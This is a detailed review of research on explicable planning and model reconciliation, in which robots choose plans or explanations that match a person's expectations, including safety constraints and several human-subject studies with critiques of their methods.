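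Often nobody has written M^H down, so Zhang and colleagues learn from people's judgements of plans instead. They assume that people make sense of a robot by linking its actions to tasks. In their example, a rover has to collect a box, store it and observe two places. An observer labels each action with the task it seems to serve, or leaves the label blank if it seems to serve none. When the rover drives away from the storage area, the observer may guess that it is going to observe something, but has no idea why it then drives straight back. The explicability score is the share of actions that have a label, so a plan of eight actions with one unlabelled scores 0.875.

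The robot uses labelled plans to train a conditional random field, a statistical model that assigns labels to the items in a sequence. The robot can then predict how a person would label a new plan. The planner uses these predictions either to choose among finished plans or to guide its search for one.

In simulations with the rover, the predicted scores generally fell between 50 and 150 per cent of the true ones, but planning with them still made the plans noticeably more explicable. When the planner used predicted predictability, average plan length rose by less than 1 per cent to 12 per cent across six trials.

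Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. The least-effort plan could therefore include extra moves that made no sense to an observer. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot and labelled 97 per cent of the actions in its explicable plans, compared with 78 per cent in its least-effort plans. They rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the least-effort plans 6.92.

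This is good evidence that the method helps where the optimal plan looks odd. But the researchers picked test problems where this was likely, so the result doesn't show how often a robot would need the method. The only label was "building tower", which made the judgements simpler than in the rover example. The roughly 15,000 training samples came from just 23 problems, with the objects repeatedly renamed.

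Acting as expected is also difficult because people revise their expectations as they watch. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) addresses this by recalculating at every step which plans the person might expect from the current state, treating more efficient plans as more likely. Once the person has seen an unexpected first move, the next one can therefore surprise them less.

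### Explicable, legible and predictable plans

Explicability is easy to confuse with legibility and predictability. A legible plan reduces the observer's uncertainty about which model the robot is using, usually about its goal. A predictable plan makes the robot's next steps evident to someone who already knows the goal. Robot motion researchers studied both properties before planning researchers did. Sreedharan and colleagues score legibility by how little uncertainty remains about the model, and predictability by how few ways of finishing the plan the observer still considers possible.

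A three-by-three grid shows how these properties differ. The robot starts in the bottom left corner and is going to the top right. Each move to a neighbouring cell counts as one step, and the observer expects the robot to take a shortest route. For legibility, suppose the observer thinks the robot may instead be going to the bottom right. For predictability, suppose the observer knows the true goal.

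| Route | Extra cost in M^H | Moves until the goal is clear | Shortest ways to finish after two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up, right, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| up, right, up, right | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| right, right, up, up | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| right, left, up, up, right, right | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The first three routes are equally explicable because no route is shorter. Going up first is more legible, since no shortest route to the bottom right starts that way. A robot that goes right twice reaches the bottom right, the other possible goal, and only its third move shows that it isn't stopping there. But after two moves this route is as predictable as going up twice, because someone who knows the goal can see only one shortest way to finish. The last route wastes two moves and leaves the observer knowing no more than they did at the start.

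A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a robot that takes a detour because its outstretched arm might hit a wall. Once the robot has set off, an observer may easily guess the rest of the route without knowing why the robot chose it.

### When the expected plan is costly, impossible or dangerous

The Fetch robot cannot carry out the three-step plan that its user expects. In other cases, the robot could follow the expected plan, but doing so would take a lot of resources. The person may also expect a dangerous plan because they don't know about a hazard.

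*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot arm that has to hand someone a box. It can put the box at A, which is closer to the person but near a cup, or at B. If the cup is empty, the robot should use A, as the person expects. If the cup is full of water, knocking it over could cause an electric shock, so the robot should use B. The person may not have noticed whether the cup is full, and will then expect A either way.

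A weighted sum of cost and explicability doesn't reliably prevent the accident. The two quantities are on different scales, and a designer who gives too much weight to explicability may get a robot that accepts almost any cost to look normal. Safe Explicable Planning instead sets a limit on how much the robot can give up. It uses MDPs for both models. Let V_R(π, s) be the expected total reward of policy π from state s in the robot model, and V_H(π, s) the same quantity in the human mental model. The robot looks for a policy that

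maximizes V_H(π, s), subject to V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R(π\*, s) for every state s

where π\* is the optimal policy in the robot model and δ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that the designer chooses. With δ = 0.9, the robot must keep at least 90 per cent of the best return it could get. Because this applies in every state, the robot can't behave well at first and take an unacceptable risk later.

Suppose B returns 100 and A returns 98 when the cup is empty. With δ = 0.9, the robot uses A. Now suppose the cup is full and the robot has a 10 per cent chance of knocking it over if it uses A, which would reduce the return by 300. The expected return from A falls to 68, so the robot uses B.

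There may be no single policy that is best from every starting state. The method therefore returns a Pareto set, which contains each safe policy that no other safe policy matches in every state and beats in at least one. It first discards any action that would break the limit even if the robot acted optimally afterwards. Then it starts from the robot's optimal policy and replaces one action at a time with a worse one, abandoning a line of search once the policy breaks the limit in any state. Hanni and colleagues prove that this finds the whole set. Starting from the policy that the person most expects and improving it until it was safe would be simpler but could miss some of the set. They also offer a faster greedy search for users who need only one policy.

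The guarantee depends on the assumption that unsafe behaviour has a low expected return. In the example, if the chance of knocking over the full cup were 2 per cent, the return from A would be 92, and the robot would accept the risk of a shock. Hanni and colleagues leave other safety criteria, such as how much the results vary, to future work. The formula also assumes that returns are not negative. If the best possible return were −10, a δ of 0.9 would require a return of at least −9, which even the optimal policy couldn't achieve.

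Safe Explicable Planning assumes that the robot already has both models. In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang had extended explicable behaviour to robots that have to learn their policy. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (2025), Hanni, Montaño and Zhang add safety to this approach. They aim to keep risk low both during and after learning, since a robot that tries unsafe actions can do harm before it finishes training.

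Changing the surroundings is sometimes better. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend this especially for tasks the robot repeats in the same place. If people in the workshop kept their drinks on a shelf, the robot could put every box at A.

### Balancing explanation against extra cost

A robot doesn't have to choose between conforming completely and explaining its cheapest plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, let it choose the plan and the explanation together. The robot must be able to carry out the plan π, and π must be optimal in the person's model once the person has heard the explanation E. Among all such pairs, the robot picks the one that minimizes

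|E| + α · (C(π, M^R) − C\*(M^R))

|E| is the number of facts in the explanation, and the bracket contains the extra cost of the plan compared with the robot's cheapest. The designer sets α, which says how many facts the robot would explain to avoid one unit of extra cost.

In their example, a rescue robot has to photograph something in a collapsed building, and rubble blocks the corridor that the commander expects it to use. The route that takes the least work goes through openings created by the collapse. To see that this route is optimal, the commander needs to learn three facts, two of them about the openings and one about the blocked corridor. The robot can instead clear the rubble from a different corridor, which takes more work but only requires the commander to know that the expected corridor is blocked.

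Suppose, for illustration, that the first route costs 10 and the second costs 14.

| α | New openings (3 facts, no extra cost) | Clearing rubble (1 fact, 4 extra) | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | take the openings and explain more |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | either |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | clear the rubble and explain less |

A low α suits a robot with a poor radio link, and a high one suits a robot with a nearly empty battery. When α is 0, only the length of the explanation matters, but here the robot must still give one fact because the plan the commander expected is impossible. Earlier methods for explicable planning could not handle such cases.

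The search algorithm, MEGA, goes through versions of the person's model in the same way as the search for a minimally complete explanation. In each version, it finds the plans the person would consider optimal, takes the one with the lowest cost for the robot, and calculates the weighted sum. It stops at a version where one of these plans is also optimal for the robot. The extra cost is then zero, so a longer explanation can't improve the result. The algorithm returns the best pair it has found. If the designer changes α, the robot can recalculate the sums without searching again.

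MEGA can find shorter explanations than the older search, which starts from a fixed plan. If the robot has several optimal plans, MEGA can pick the one that needs the least explaining. Checking every optimal plan in every version of the model is slow, so Chakraborti and colleagues tested an approximation that checks only the first optimal plan it finds. The approximation can miss good compromises, and with ten differences between the models, it still took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes on six test problems. The robot does this work while planning, though, so the person doesn't have to ask for an explanation and then wait.

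In a study of the trade-off, 27 people played the commander. They saw a map and a route, and had to say whether the route was optimal. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation cost 5. The plans had these average costs:

| Type of plan | Facts to explain | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cheapest | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully expected | 0 | 16 |

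Moving from the lowest-cost plan to the compromise added about 2 units of plan cost for each fact that no longer needed explaining, while eliminating the last fact added 7.5. These rates are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps, but they suggest that avoiding explanation altogether can add more to the plan's cost than it is worth.

Participants asked for explanations about as often for compromise plans as for the robot's optimal plans, which makes sense because both look suboptimal until the robot explains them. They asked less often when the plan was the one they expected, though still almost a third of the time. This comparison is based on only 12 responses for compromise plans and 13 for expected ones. If it holds up, compromise mainly benefits the robot, which has less to explain, and does little to prevent the person's initial confusion. Chakraborti and colleagues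 conclude that the objective should also include the effort of analysing a plan. They also propose that robots learn α for each user, because participants seemed to divide into a cautious group and a less cautious one.

### When to give an explanation

Robots can also behave as expected at first and explain changes later. Chakraborti and colleagues imagine a robot that can perform new manoeuvres after a software update. It could introduce a few of them with an explanation and otherwise behave as before, so that its user gets used to the changes gradually.

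The same idea applies within a single task. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a man who has run out of coffee beans, whose car has broken down and who has an early meeting. They argue that a voice assistant should mention the beans when he is about to make coffee and the car when he needs to call a taxi, rather than tell him everything when he wakes up.

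Their method compares the robot's plan with the one the person expects and finds the first step where they differ. Just before that step, the robot gives only the facts needed to make the two plans match through that step. It repeats this until the plans agree. But a later fact can make an earlier step look wrong, as when the Fetch's user learns about crouching. In the practical version of the method, the robot goes back and revises the explanation when this happens. It therefore has to prepare all the pieces before it starts, even though it delivers them one at a time.

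A second version only ensures that the next action makes sense, assuming that busy people don't reconsider earlier ones. In a third, the person may see several plans as equally good, and the robot doesn't explain itself yet if any of them begins like its own. To check this, the robot compares the lowest plan cost in the person's current model with the lowest cost in that model for a plan that starts with the robot's own steps. If the two are equal, the robot can wait to explain.

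On ten simulated problems, the average piece contained 1 to 1.7 facts, while a minimally complete explanation gave 3 to 6 facts at once. In total, the first two versions needed at least as many facts as the minimally complete explanation, while the third always needed fewer because it accepts ties.

Zakershahrak and colleagues then asked people recruited online to supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles. The introduction given to participants left out several facts, such as that the rover had limited storage and had to calibrate its camera. Participants judged whether each of the rover's 30 actions was questionable. Two were random actions that the researchers had inserted.

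| How the rover explained | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| One fact at a time, spread evenly | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Timed to match the plan so far | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Timed to match the next action | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Timed to match any optimal plan | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People who received timed explanations raised fewer false alarms and reported a lower workload. The three timed versions did not differ significantly from one another. People probably benefit from hearing a fact when it bears on what the robot is about to do. Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that the small size of the pieces mattered most, but the evenly spread explanations also came in small pieces and did worst.

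The researchers excluded 56 of the 150 participants, mostly for failing to spot the two random actions. That is a large share, and spotting those actions is close to the skill the study measured. However, each group lost between 10 and 12 people, so the exclusions probably don't account for the differences between groups. A more important limitation is that the researchers knew exactly which facts participants lacked, because they had left those facts out of the introduction. A robot at work would have to find out what its user didn't know before it could decide when to mention it.

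## What if the person's beliefs, reasoning or vocabulary are unknown or different?

Basic model reconciliation assumes that the robot knows M^H exactly, that M^H is expressed in the robot's own formal language, and that the person plans as well as the robot. In practice, a robot may have to guess some of the user's beliefs, or may know only what has surprised earlier users. Researchers have mostly relaxed these assumptions one at a time, so a method that handles unknown beliefs usually still assumes a shared vocabulary.

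### Uncertain beliefs

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) lets the robot mark parts of M^H as "possible" when it doesn't know whether the person believes them. These parts can be preconditions or effects of actions, or facts in the starting state or the goal. With k possible parts there are 2^k candidate models, and the method assumes that one of them is what the person really believes.

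Suppose the Fetch knows that its user hasn't been told that it must tuck its hand before it moves, or that tucking lowers its torso. It isn't sure whether the user knows that it must also crouch before it moves, so it has two candidate models of the user, one with the crouching requirement and one without it.

| What the robot says | If the user doesn't know about crouching | If the user knows about crouching |
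|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked hand | the plan looks right | the plan seems to lack a crouch |
| Tucking lowers the torso | the tucking looks unnecessary | the plan looks right |
| Both | the plan looks right | the plan looks right |

Each user needs only one fact, but that fact doesn't help the other user, so the robot has to give both to be safe. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation that works for every candidate a conformant explanation. They define an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the candidates for which it works. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the user knows about crouching, the explanation about the tucked hand has a robustness of 0.3, the one about the torso 0.7, and the two together 1.

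The number of candidates doubles with each possible fact, so checking them one by one soon becomes slow. Sreedharan and colleagues check only two. In the most permissive candidate, actions have none of their possible preconditions and add every fact that they might add, and the goal is as small as it can be. The most restrictive candidate is the opposite. If the robot's plan works in the most restrictive candidate, it works in all of them. If it is also optimal in the most permissive candidate, it is optimal in all of them, because every plan that works in another candidate also works there. The search for a minimally complete explanation can then run much as before, applying each edit to both candidates. With 2 candidates, this took 11 seconds, about as long as finding a separate explanation for each. With 16, it took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for separate explanations.

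A conformant explanation often includes things the person already knows. In one rescue example, the robot is unsure what the commander believes about two paths, about whether the robot can use its hands, and about whether clearing rubble requires them. To cover all 16 possible sets of beliefs, the robot gives three facts, but the commander already knows one of them, that clearing rubble requires hands.

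To avoid this, the robot can ask questions. In the Fetch example, it could ask whether the user knows about crouching, and a single fact would then be enough whatever they answered. A conditional explanation is a plan for a conversation of this kind, which specifies what to ask or say next given the answers so far. In a faster version, the robot guesses what the person believes, finds an explanation that would work if it had guessed right, and only then asks about the guesses. Sreedharan and colleagues compared the three methods on 15 problems, using simulated people whose answers were always accurate. Three of the problems show the pattern:

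| Problem | One explanation for all candidates | Conditional explanation | Guess first, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld 1 | 6 facts (135 s) | 3 questions, 5 facts (141 s) | 3 questions, 3 facts (20 s) |
| Logistics 3 | 5 facts (246 s) | 2 questions, 4 facts (298 s) | 4 questions, 4 facts (18 s) |
| Rover 4 | 4 facts (103 s) | 1 question, 3 facts (253 s) | 1 question, 4 facts (4 s) |

The conditional explanation contained fewer facts than the conformant one in 7 of the 15 problems and never contained more. But questions also take effort, and in 10 of the 15 problems the questions and facts together outnumbered the facts in the conformant explanation, so a user might have preferred to hear everything at once. The clearest gain is in the robot's time, since guessing first never took more than 27 seconds.

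Asking also lets the robot find out which of the person's mistakes happen to make its plan look right, and it can leave those uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as lying by omission, though people also choose which reasons to give when they explain things to each other.

A robot can use the same method to explain a plan to several people at once. It treats the beliefs they all hold as known and those that only some of them hold as possible. In a demonstration, a robot gave the same three facts as an explanation to a commander outside a building and a teammate inside, though only the teammate needed all three. Merging people's beliefs this way can produce combinations that nobody in the group holds, so the explanation may be longer than necessary.

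*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) sets a lower standard than success in every candidate. It builds on the logical version of reconciliation, where φ is the statement to be explained. The agent's estimate of the person's beliefs is now a probability distribution P_h, and φ needs explaining if P_h(φ) < 1. The facts in the explanation, ε⁺, only have to make φ more likely:

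P_h(φ | ε⁺) > P_h(φ)

Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.3 would satisfy this condition but would probably leave the listener unconvinced, so the paper also defines an "explanatory gain".

These methods still need someone to list everything the person might believe, in the robot's vocabulary. In the 2018 experiments, the simulated person's true model was always among the candidates. If a real user holds a belief that nobody listed, such as that the Fetch can throw, even an explanation with a robustness of 1 can fail.

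### Beliefs that nobody has written down

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo Hernandez and colleagues, 2019), the robot learns to predict which of its actions will surprise people, and how hearing a particular message changes this, without needing a written M^H.

In one example, a warehouse robot carries packages to a chute but sometimes detours to a station where it recharges and where fragile boxes have to be inspected. The detour puzzles a new employee. The robot could ask which action looks odd and then give facts about that action, but this might not help. If the robot says it recharges at the station, an employee who thinks its battery is full will still be puzzled.

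To train the system, people watch the robot after reading some of the messages and label each step as explicable or not. A step consists of a state, an action and the next state. A decision tree then learns a function L, which takes a step and a set of messages and returns 1 if people who have read those messages would find the step explicable, and 0 if they wouldn't. To explain a run it has just completed, the robot chooses the set of messages Ψ that minimizes

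cost(Ψ) + α · (number of steps for which L is 0 after Ψ)

The designer sets α, which determines how much the robot will say to remove one surprise. This extends earlier work on explicable plans, where the robot also learned from labels but couldn't change people's judgements by telling them something.

Sreedharan and colleagues first tried this with simulated users in three small grid worlds. To create each user, they changed three parameters of the robot's model at random, such as the position of a box or the chance of slipping. A simple decision tree could learn to predict these users' labels from 900 examples or fewer.

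They then recruited 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch the warehouse robot. Its battery was full, but it had to visit the station because it was carrying a fragile box. Participants saw eight runs. The first had no explanation, and each of the others followed one of seven messages, in random order. The researchers excluded seven people who saw nothing odd in the first run. Using the labels from the other 38, the decision tree reached an average score of 0.935 in cross-validation, where each part of the data in turn serves as the test set.

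This is less impressive than it sounds, because only about 7 per cent of the steps in one test set were labelled "inexplicable", so a program that always answered "explicable" would have been right about 93 per cent of the time. The tree's individual predictions are better evidence that it learned something useful. It predicted that people would find the visit to the station odd without an explanation, and that one message, "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1", would be enough to change this. A minimally complete explanation would also have included the fact that the box was fragile. People apparently worked that out for themselves, which a robot relying on a formal model of their beliefs would not have predicted.

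The study tested whether the robot could predict people's labels, but not whether the messages it would choose help new users. The method assumes that the people who provided the labels share the target user's beliefs, that the order of the messages doesn't matter, that the robot's model is at least as detailed as the user's, and that the robot and user share some vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into types and learning a separate function for each, but the robot would then have to identify each new user's type.

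Model-free reconciliation also lacks a safeguard found in the original method, which only lets the robot make edits that are true in its own model. The model-free formula doesn't require messages to be true, and a false message would score better than a true one if it removed more surprise. Sreedharan and colleagues call the similarity between the mechanisms for explaining and for lying "rather troubling". Designers can add this requirement by restricting the list to true messages, as Sreedharan and colleagues did.

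### Weaker reasoning

In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati address the gap in inferential ability by simplifying the model used in the explanation. They had earlier used simplified models to answer users who suggest an alternative plan, known as a foil. A foil makes the user's task much easier. Users can see that their own plan fails by following it to the point where it goes wrong, whereas checking that the robot's plan is optimal would require them to rule out every better plan.

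*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) simplifies a model by dropping fluents from it. Any precondition that mentions a dropped fluent disappears, so every plan that works in the full model still works in the simpler one, along with some that would fail in reality. So if a foil fails in the simpler model, it also fails in the full one, and the robot can leave the remaining detail out of its explanation.

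The robot doesn't know how detailed the user's model is, but it can infer that the foil works in that model. It starts from the simplest models in which the foil works and looks for a minimal set of fluents to add back so that the foil fails. The resulting explanation also works for a user with a more detailed model, since extra detail can only rule out more plans.

In one example, a Mars rover returns to its lander to recharge before it samples a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The operator may not know about the rover's storage or any of its three battery thresholds. The rover only needs to say that sampling requires a battery level above 75 per cent.

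A demonstration with a Fetch robot shows how an explanation's level of detail can depend on the question. The robot is putting away groceries and wants a person to put the sugar on a high shelf. A novice asks why it doesn't do this itself, and it answers that it can't reach the shelf. An expert suggests a particular way to grip the jar. The expert couldn't verify from "I can't reach" that this grip would fail, so the robot explains that gripping the jar near the bottom would make its arm hit the table.

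If the user suggests several foils, the robot can also deal with each one separately, because a group of fluents can't refute a foil that none of them refutes alone. Choosing the lowest-cost group that refutes every foil is still hard, because it is equivalent to set cover, which is NP-complete. A greedy search repeatedly picks the fluent with the lowest cost per foil refuted. The paper gives an upper bound of ln k times the minimum cost for this search, where k is the largest number of foils that one fluent can refute. This can't be right when k is 1, since ln 1 is 0. The standard bound is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the minimum.

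Sreedharan and colleagues tested the searches on 30 problems in each of five domains. They measured the cost of an explanation by the number of changes it makes to the user's model, since one fluent can appear in many actions. These are the average results with four foils in two of the domains:

| Domain | Changes if the robot explains everything | Cheapest explanation | Greedy explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
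| Rover | 193 | 10.9 (204 s) | 11.4 (49 s) |
| Sokoban | 221 | 136.4 (9 s) | 141.9 (5 s) |

The greedy explanations were only slightly larger than the smallest ones and took much less time to find in Rover. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, even the smallest explanation contained more than half of all the changes. There were few candidate fluents, and each affected a large part of the model. Simplification helps most when the facts that matter can be separated from the rest.

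The 2018 method can only refute foils that fail. If the user's suggestion would work but take longer, the robot has to compare how long the two plans take instead. The method also assumes that the user's beliefs are incomplete but not false, and that the user and the robot share a vocabulary. The paper reports no study with people, so it doesn't show that users find the simpler answers easier to follow.

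### Different vocabulary

Dropping fluents works only if the robot's model has fluents the user would recognize. A system that plans with a neural network or a simulator may have none. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) lets such a system keep its own model and explain its decisions in concepts the user provides.

They illustrate the method with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to get past a skull to reach a key. The system plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20. If the user asks why it doesn't walk left, the system tries this in its own model, finds that it fails, and reports that moving left requires that no skull be on the left. If the user suggests attacking the skull (an action the researchers added to the game), the plan works but costs too much, and the system reports that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least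 500. When a suggested plan fails, the system explains only the first step that goes wrong, and it names a single missing precondition to keep the answer short.

The system needs a classifier for each concept that detects whether the concept is present in one of the system's internal states. For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers chose ten concepts per screen and used scripts to collect about 600 positive examples of each and twice as many negative ones. The classifiers were right 99.7 per cent of the time on average. For two versions of Sokoban, the concepts came from graduate students who had played the game. Six students named 25 concepts for one version, of which the researchers kept 18, and seven named 38 for the other, of which they kept 32. The image classifiers they trained for these concepts were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

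To find out why an action failed, the system lists the concepts that were absent at the time. It then samples similar states by taking random steps from the plan or the foil. If the action works in a state where one of the listed concepts is absent, that concept can't be a precondition, and the system crosses it off. Suppose "no skull on the left" and "holding the key" were both false when the player failed to move left. Once the system finds a state where the player moves left without the key, only the skull remains as an explanation. If the system crosses off every concept, the user's vocabulary doesn't contain the reason.

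Crossing off concepts in this way requires perfect detectors. Suppose the detector for the true precondition misses it in 1 per cent of states, independently each time. Over 100 states in which the action works, there is a 63 per cent chance that the detector will miss the precondition at least once, and the system will then cross it off. Sreedharan and colleagues saw this happen with some of their less accurate detectors. The system eliminated the true precondition and was left with an empty list, so it would have wrongly attributed its detector's mistake to the user's vocabulary.

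Their solution is to keep a probability for each concept and drop it only when this falls below 1 per cent. Let p be the current probability that a concept is a precondition, and q the share of all nearby states in which the concept is present. If the system sees the action work in a state where the concept is present, and the detector is reliable, the new probability is

p / (p + q · (1 − p))

If a concept's probability starts at p = 0.5, one observation raises it to 0.83 when the concept is present in a fifth of states, but only to 0.503 when it is present in 99 per cent of them. When the detector reports that the concept is absent, the probability falls by an amount that depends on how often the detector makes mistakes, so a single error no longer eliminates the right answer.

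With this correction, the system found the right explanation in every test, but often without much confidence. Three of the four preconditions in Montezuma's Revenge ended with a probability of about 0.5, because they were true almost everywhere and seeing them was therefore weak evidence. The fourth reached 0.86. A high probability threshold for giving an explanation would have ruled out three correct ones. The calculation also treats the concepts as independent, but many of the students' concepts overlapped or meant the same thing.

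Sreedharan and colleagues ran two studies to see whether such explanations help. In the first, participants chose between an explanation that used concepts and a plainer one that showed the failed action or listed the cost of each step. For failed actions, 19 of 20 people preferred the one that used concepts. For costs, the paper reports 16 of 20 in its main results but 14 in its appendix, and 14 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

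In the second study, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. If they broke this rule, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group read the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that matter most to an AI player.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
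|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 s | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 s | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The maps highlighted the switch but didn't show players what to do with it. The result shows that stating a rule in familiar words helps more than highlighting part of a picture, which is a fairly weak baseline. All participants had also studied five concepts and taken a quiz on them before playing, so the researchers knew the explanation would use words the players understood.

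The method still needs a model that the system can simulate accurately, and it assumes that the system acts in line with this model. A learned system might not, and then the explanation could be true of the game without being the reason for the system's choice. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts could easily confirm what that user already believes, which is one reason they attach a probability to each explanation.

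Someone also has to supply the concepts and the labelled examples. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building shared databases of common concepts for each kind of task, so that individual users don't have to provide them all. If the available concepts aren't enough, the system could highlight the parts of the state that seem important and ask the user to name what they see there. It would then test the new concept as it does the others before using it in an explanation.

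## Do people explain, understand and trust in this way?

When Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation in 2017, they tested it only on simulated listeners. Tim Miller, who studies what AI can learn from how people explain things to each other, and two colleagues had complained that most methods for explaining AI rested on their developers' intuitions. In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues reported two studies with human participants to find out whether people explain plans by correcting a listener's beliefs, and whether people understand such explanations. These studies also matter for the later work on value alignment, because its experiments had no human participants.

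Both studies use the rescue scenario with the commander's outdated map, so M^R and M^H differ only in what the map shows.

### Explaining a plan to a teammate

In the first study, students took the robot's role. They saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's outdated map, and marked changes on the teammate's map to show that the plan worked and that no other plan was better. Each student explained 12 plans. The researchers excluded five students who had misunderstood the instructions and kept the data from the other 22.

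Twelve of the 22 people could give as much information as they liked, and mostly listed every difference between the two maps. The other ten had to give as little as they thought necessary, and mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Few people in either group gave plan patches.

Chakraborti and colleagues wrongly expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest that listing everything was easy because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit. The second group's results show that people can find short explanations when they have to, but not that they prefer them.

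The study is weaker evidence that people naturally explain plans by correcting beliefs. Participants had just learned how to annotate a map, which was also their task. Chakraborti and colleagues say they primed people this way on purpose, to compare different kinds of correction. The instructions also favoured complete explanations over plan patches, because participants had to show that the plan was optimal, and a plan patch may show only that it works.

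Afterwards, most participants in the first group agreed that correcting the map was necessary, but they were less sure that it was sufficient. The group that had to be brief was less confident overall and also rated the corrections as more necessary than sufficient. Many people in the first group had added written notes. Some participants compared the plan's cost with that of the alternatives, and some argued against routes the teammate might have preferred. Others left out facts the teammate could infer from watching the plan succeed, such as that a corridor is clear when the robot has already driven down it.

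The cost comparisons are a problem for the basic theory, which assumes that a listener with the right map will see for themselves that the plan is optimal. Some participants evidently didn't expect their teammate to see this.

### Judging a robot's plans

In the second study, 27 people played the commander in the game from the discussion of compromise plans. Each participant judged 12 maps. On six, the robot always followed its own optimal plan, and anyone who asked for an explanation received a minimally complete explanation, a plan patch or a full list of differences, chosen at random. On the other six, the robot could also follow a compromise plan or the plan the person expected. The researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although all the plans were possible.

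People who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer. After a complete explanation of the robot's optimal plan, the right answer was always "optimal", so someone who simply believed the robot would have done well. Plan patches were a harder test. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), the patch showed that the plan worked but not that it was the best one. Participants generally recognized this and judged the plan suboptimal, which the researchers counted as correct.

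The robot's plan was optimal in these cases, so participants reasoned well from incomplete information but reached a false conclusion. This is good evidence that people update their beliefs much as model reconciliation predicts, at least when they can check a route on a map. It also means that they depend heavily on which information the robot gives them.

The theory was less successful at predicting when people would want an explanation. It predicts that they will ask when the plan looks suboptimal on their own map, but about 40 per cent of the time they didn't. People also asked for explanations when the plan was the one they should have expected, which the theory does not predict. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the missing requests mainly to people's limited ability to work out the best route. They also looked for a decline in requests during the game, which might have indicated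 growing trust, but found no clear trend.

The payments may account for some of the unnecessary requests. Participants received the full $10 bonus if they scored at least 540 points, and someone who asked for an explanation every time and made no mistakes would score exactly 12 × (50 − 5) = 540. A single wrong answer reduced the bonus to $7, even for a player who never asked. Participants therefore had good reason to ask whenever they were unsure, so the missing requests are more surprising. The numbers behind these percentages are not entirely clear. The 2018 version of the paper reports 382 cases in which the plan needed explaining, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have judged only 324 plans.

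Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study. But nobody played without access to explanations, and the researchers did not measure trust at the start. Participants may have come to trust the robot simply because they saw it produce 12 plans that worked.

More recent studies of explanation elsewhere in AI have used designs that could settle this. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive either explanations of an AI agent's failures or no explanations. It measured whether people could identify the causes of the failures separately from whether they felt satisfied or trusted the agent. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) includes a third group that receives placebic explanations, which look like explanations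 but contain nothing useful. After a practice session, all three groups solve ten more problems, which test what people learned, not just what they liked. In the rescue game, a placebic explanation might be "the robot compared several routes and chose this one". If that raised trust as much as a list of blocked corridors, corrected beliefs would not be the reason for the increase.

### How far the results generalize

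Both samples were small, and the participants were young. Those in the second study were between 19 and 31, and at least 22 of the 27 were men. The use of maps is a more important limitation. The algorithm treats all differences between models the same way, whether they are blocked corridors or missing preconditions. But a blocked corridor is probably much easier for a person to understand, because they can see it on the map and trace a way around it. Learning that a Fetch robot must tuck its arm before it moves requires them to think about how the robot works. Chakraborti and colleagues chose the rescue scenario partly because non-experts can easily visualize it.

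The researchers also knew exactly what the participants believed about the building, because they had supplied the maps. They argue that this is realistic for rescue teams, which start with a shared blueprint. They also argue that their results should still apply when M^H is uncertain, because later methods can handle that uncertainty without affecting the output of model reconciliation. This second argument is doubtful because explanations that allow for uncertainty are often longer, and the studies did not test how well people cope with the extra facts.

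### Contrastive, selective and social

Miller reviewed social science research on explanation and identified three important properties. Explanations are contrastive, as Lombrozo had also said. They are selective, because people pick out a few causes from many. They are also social, in that the speaker takes the listener's beliefs into account.

In their 2020 survey of explainable planning, Chakraborti and colleagues match each property to a part of model reconciliation. Requiring the plan to be optimal in the corrected model makes the explanation contrastive, because the plan must then be at least as good as every alternative. Choosing the smallest set of corrections makes it selective, and starting from M^H makes it social.

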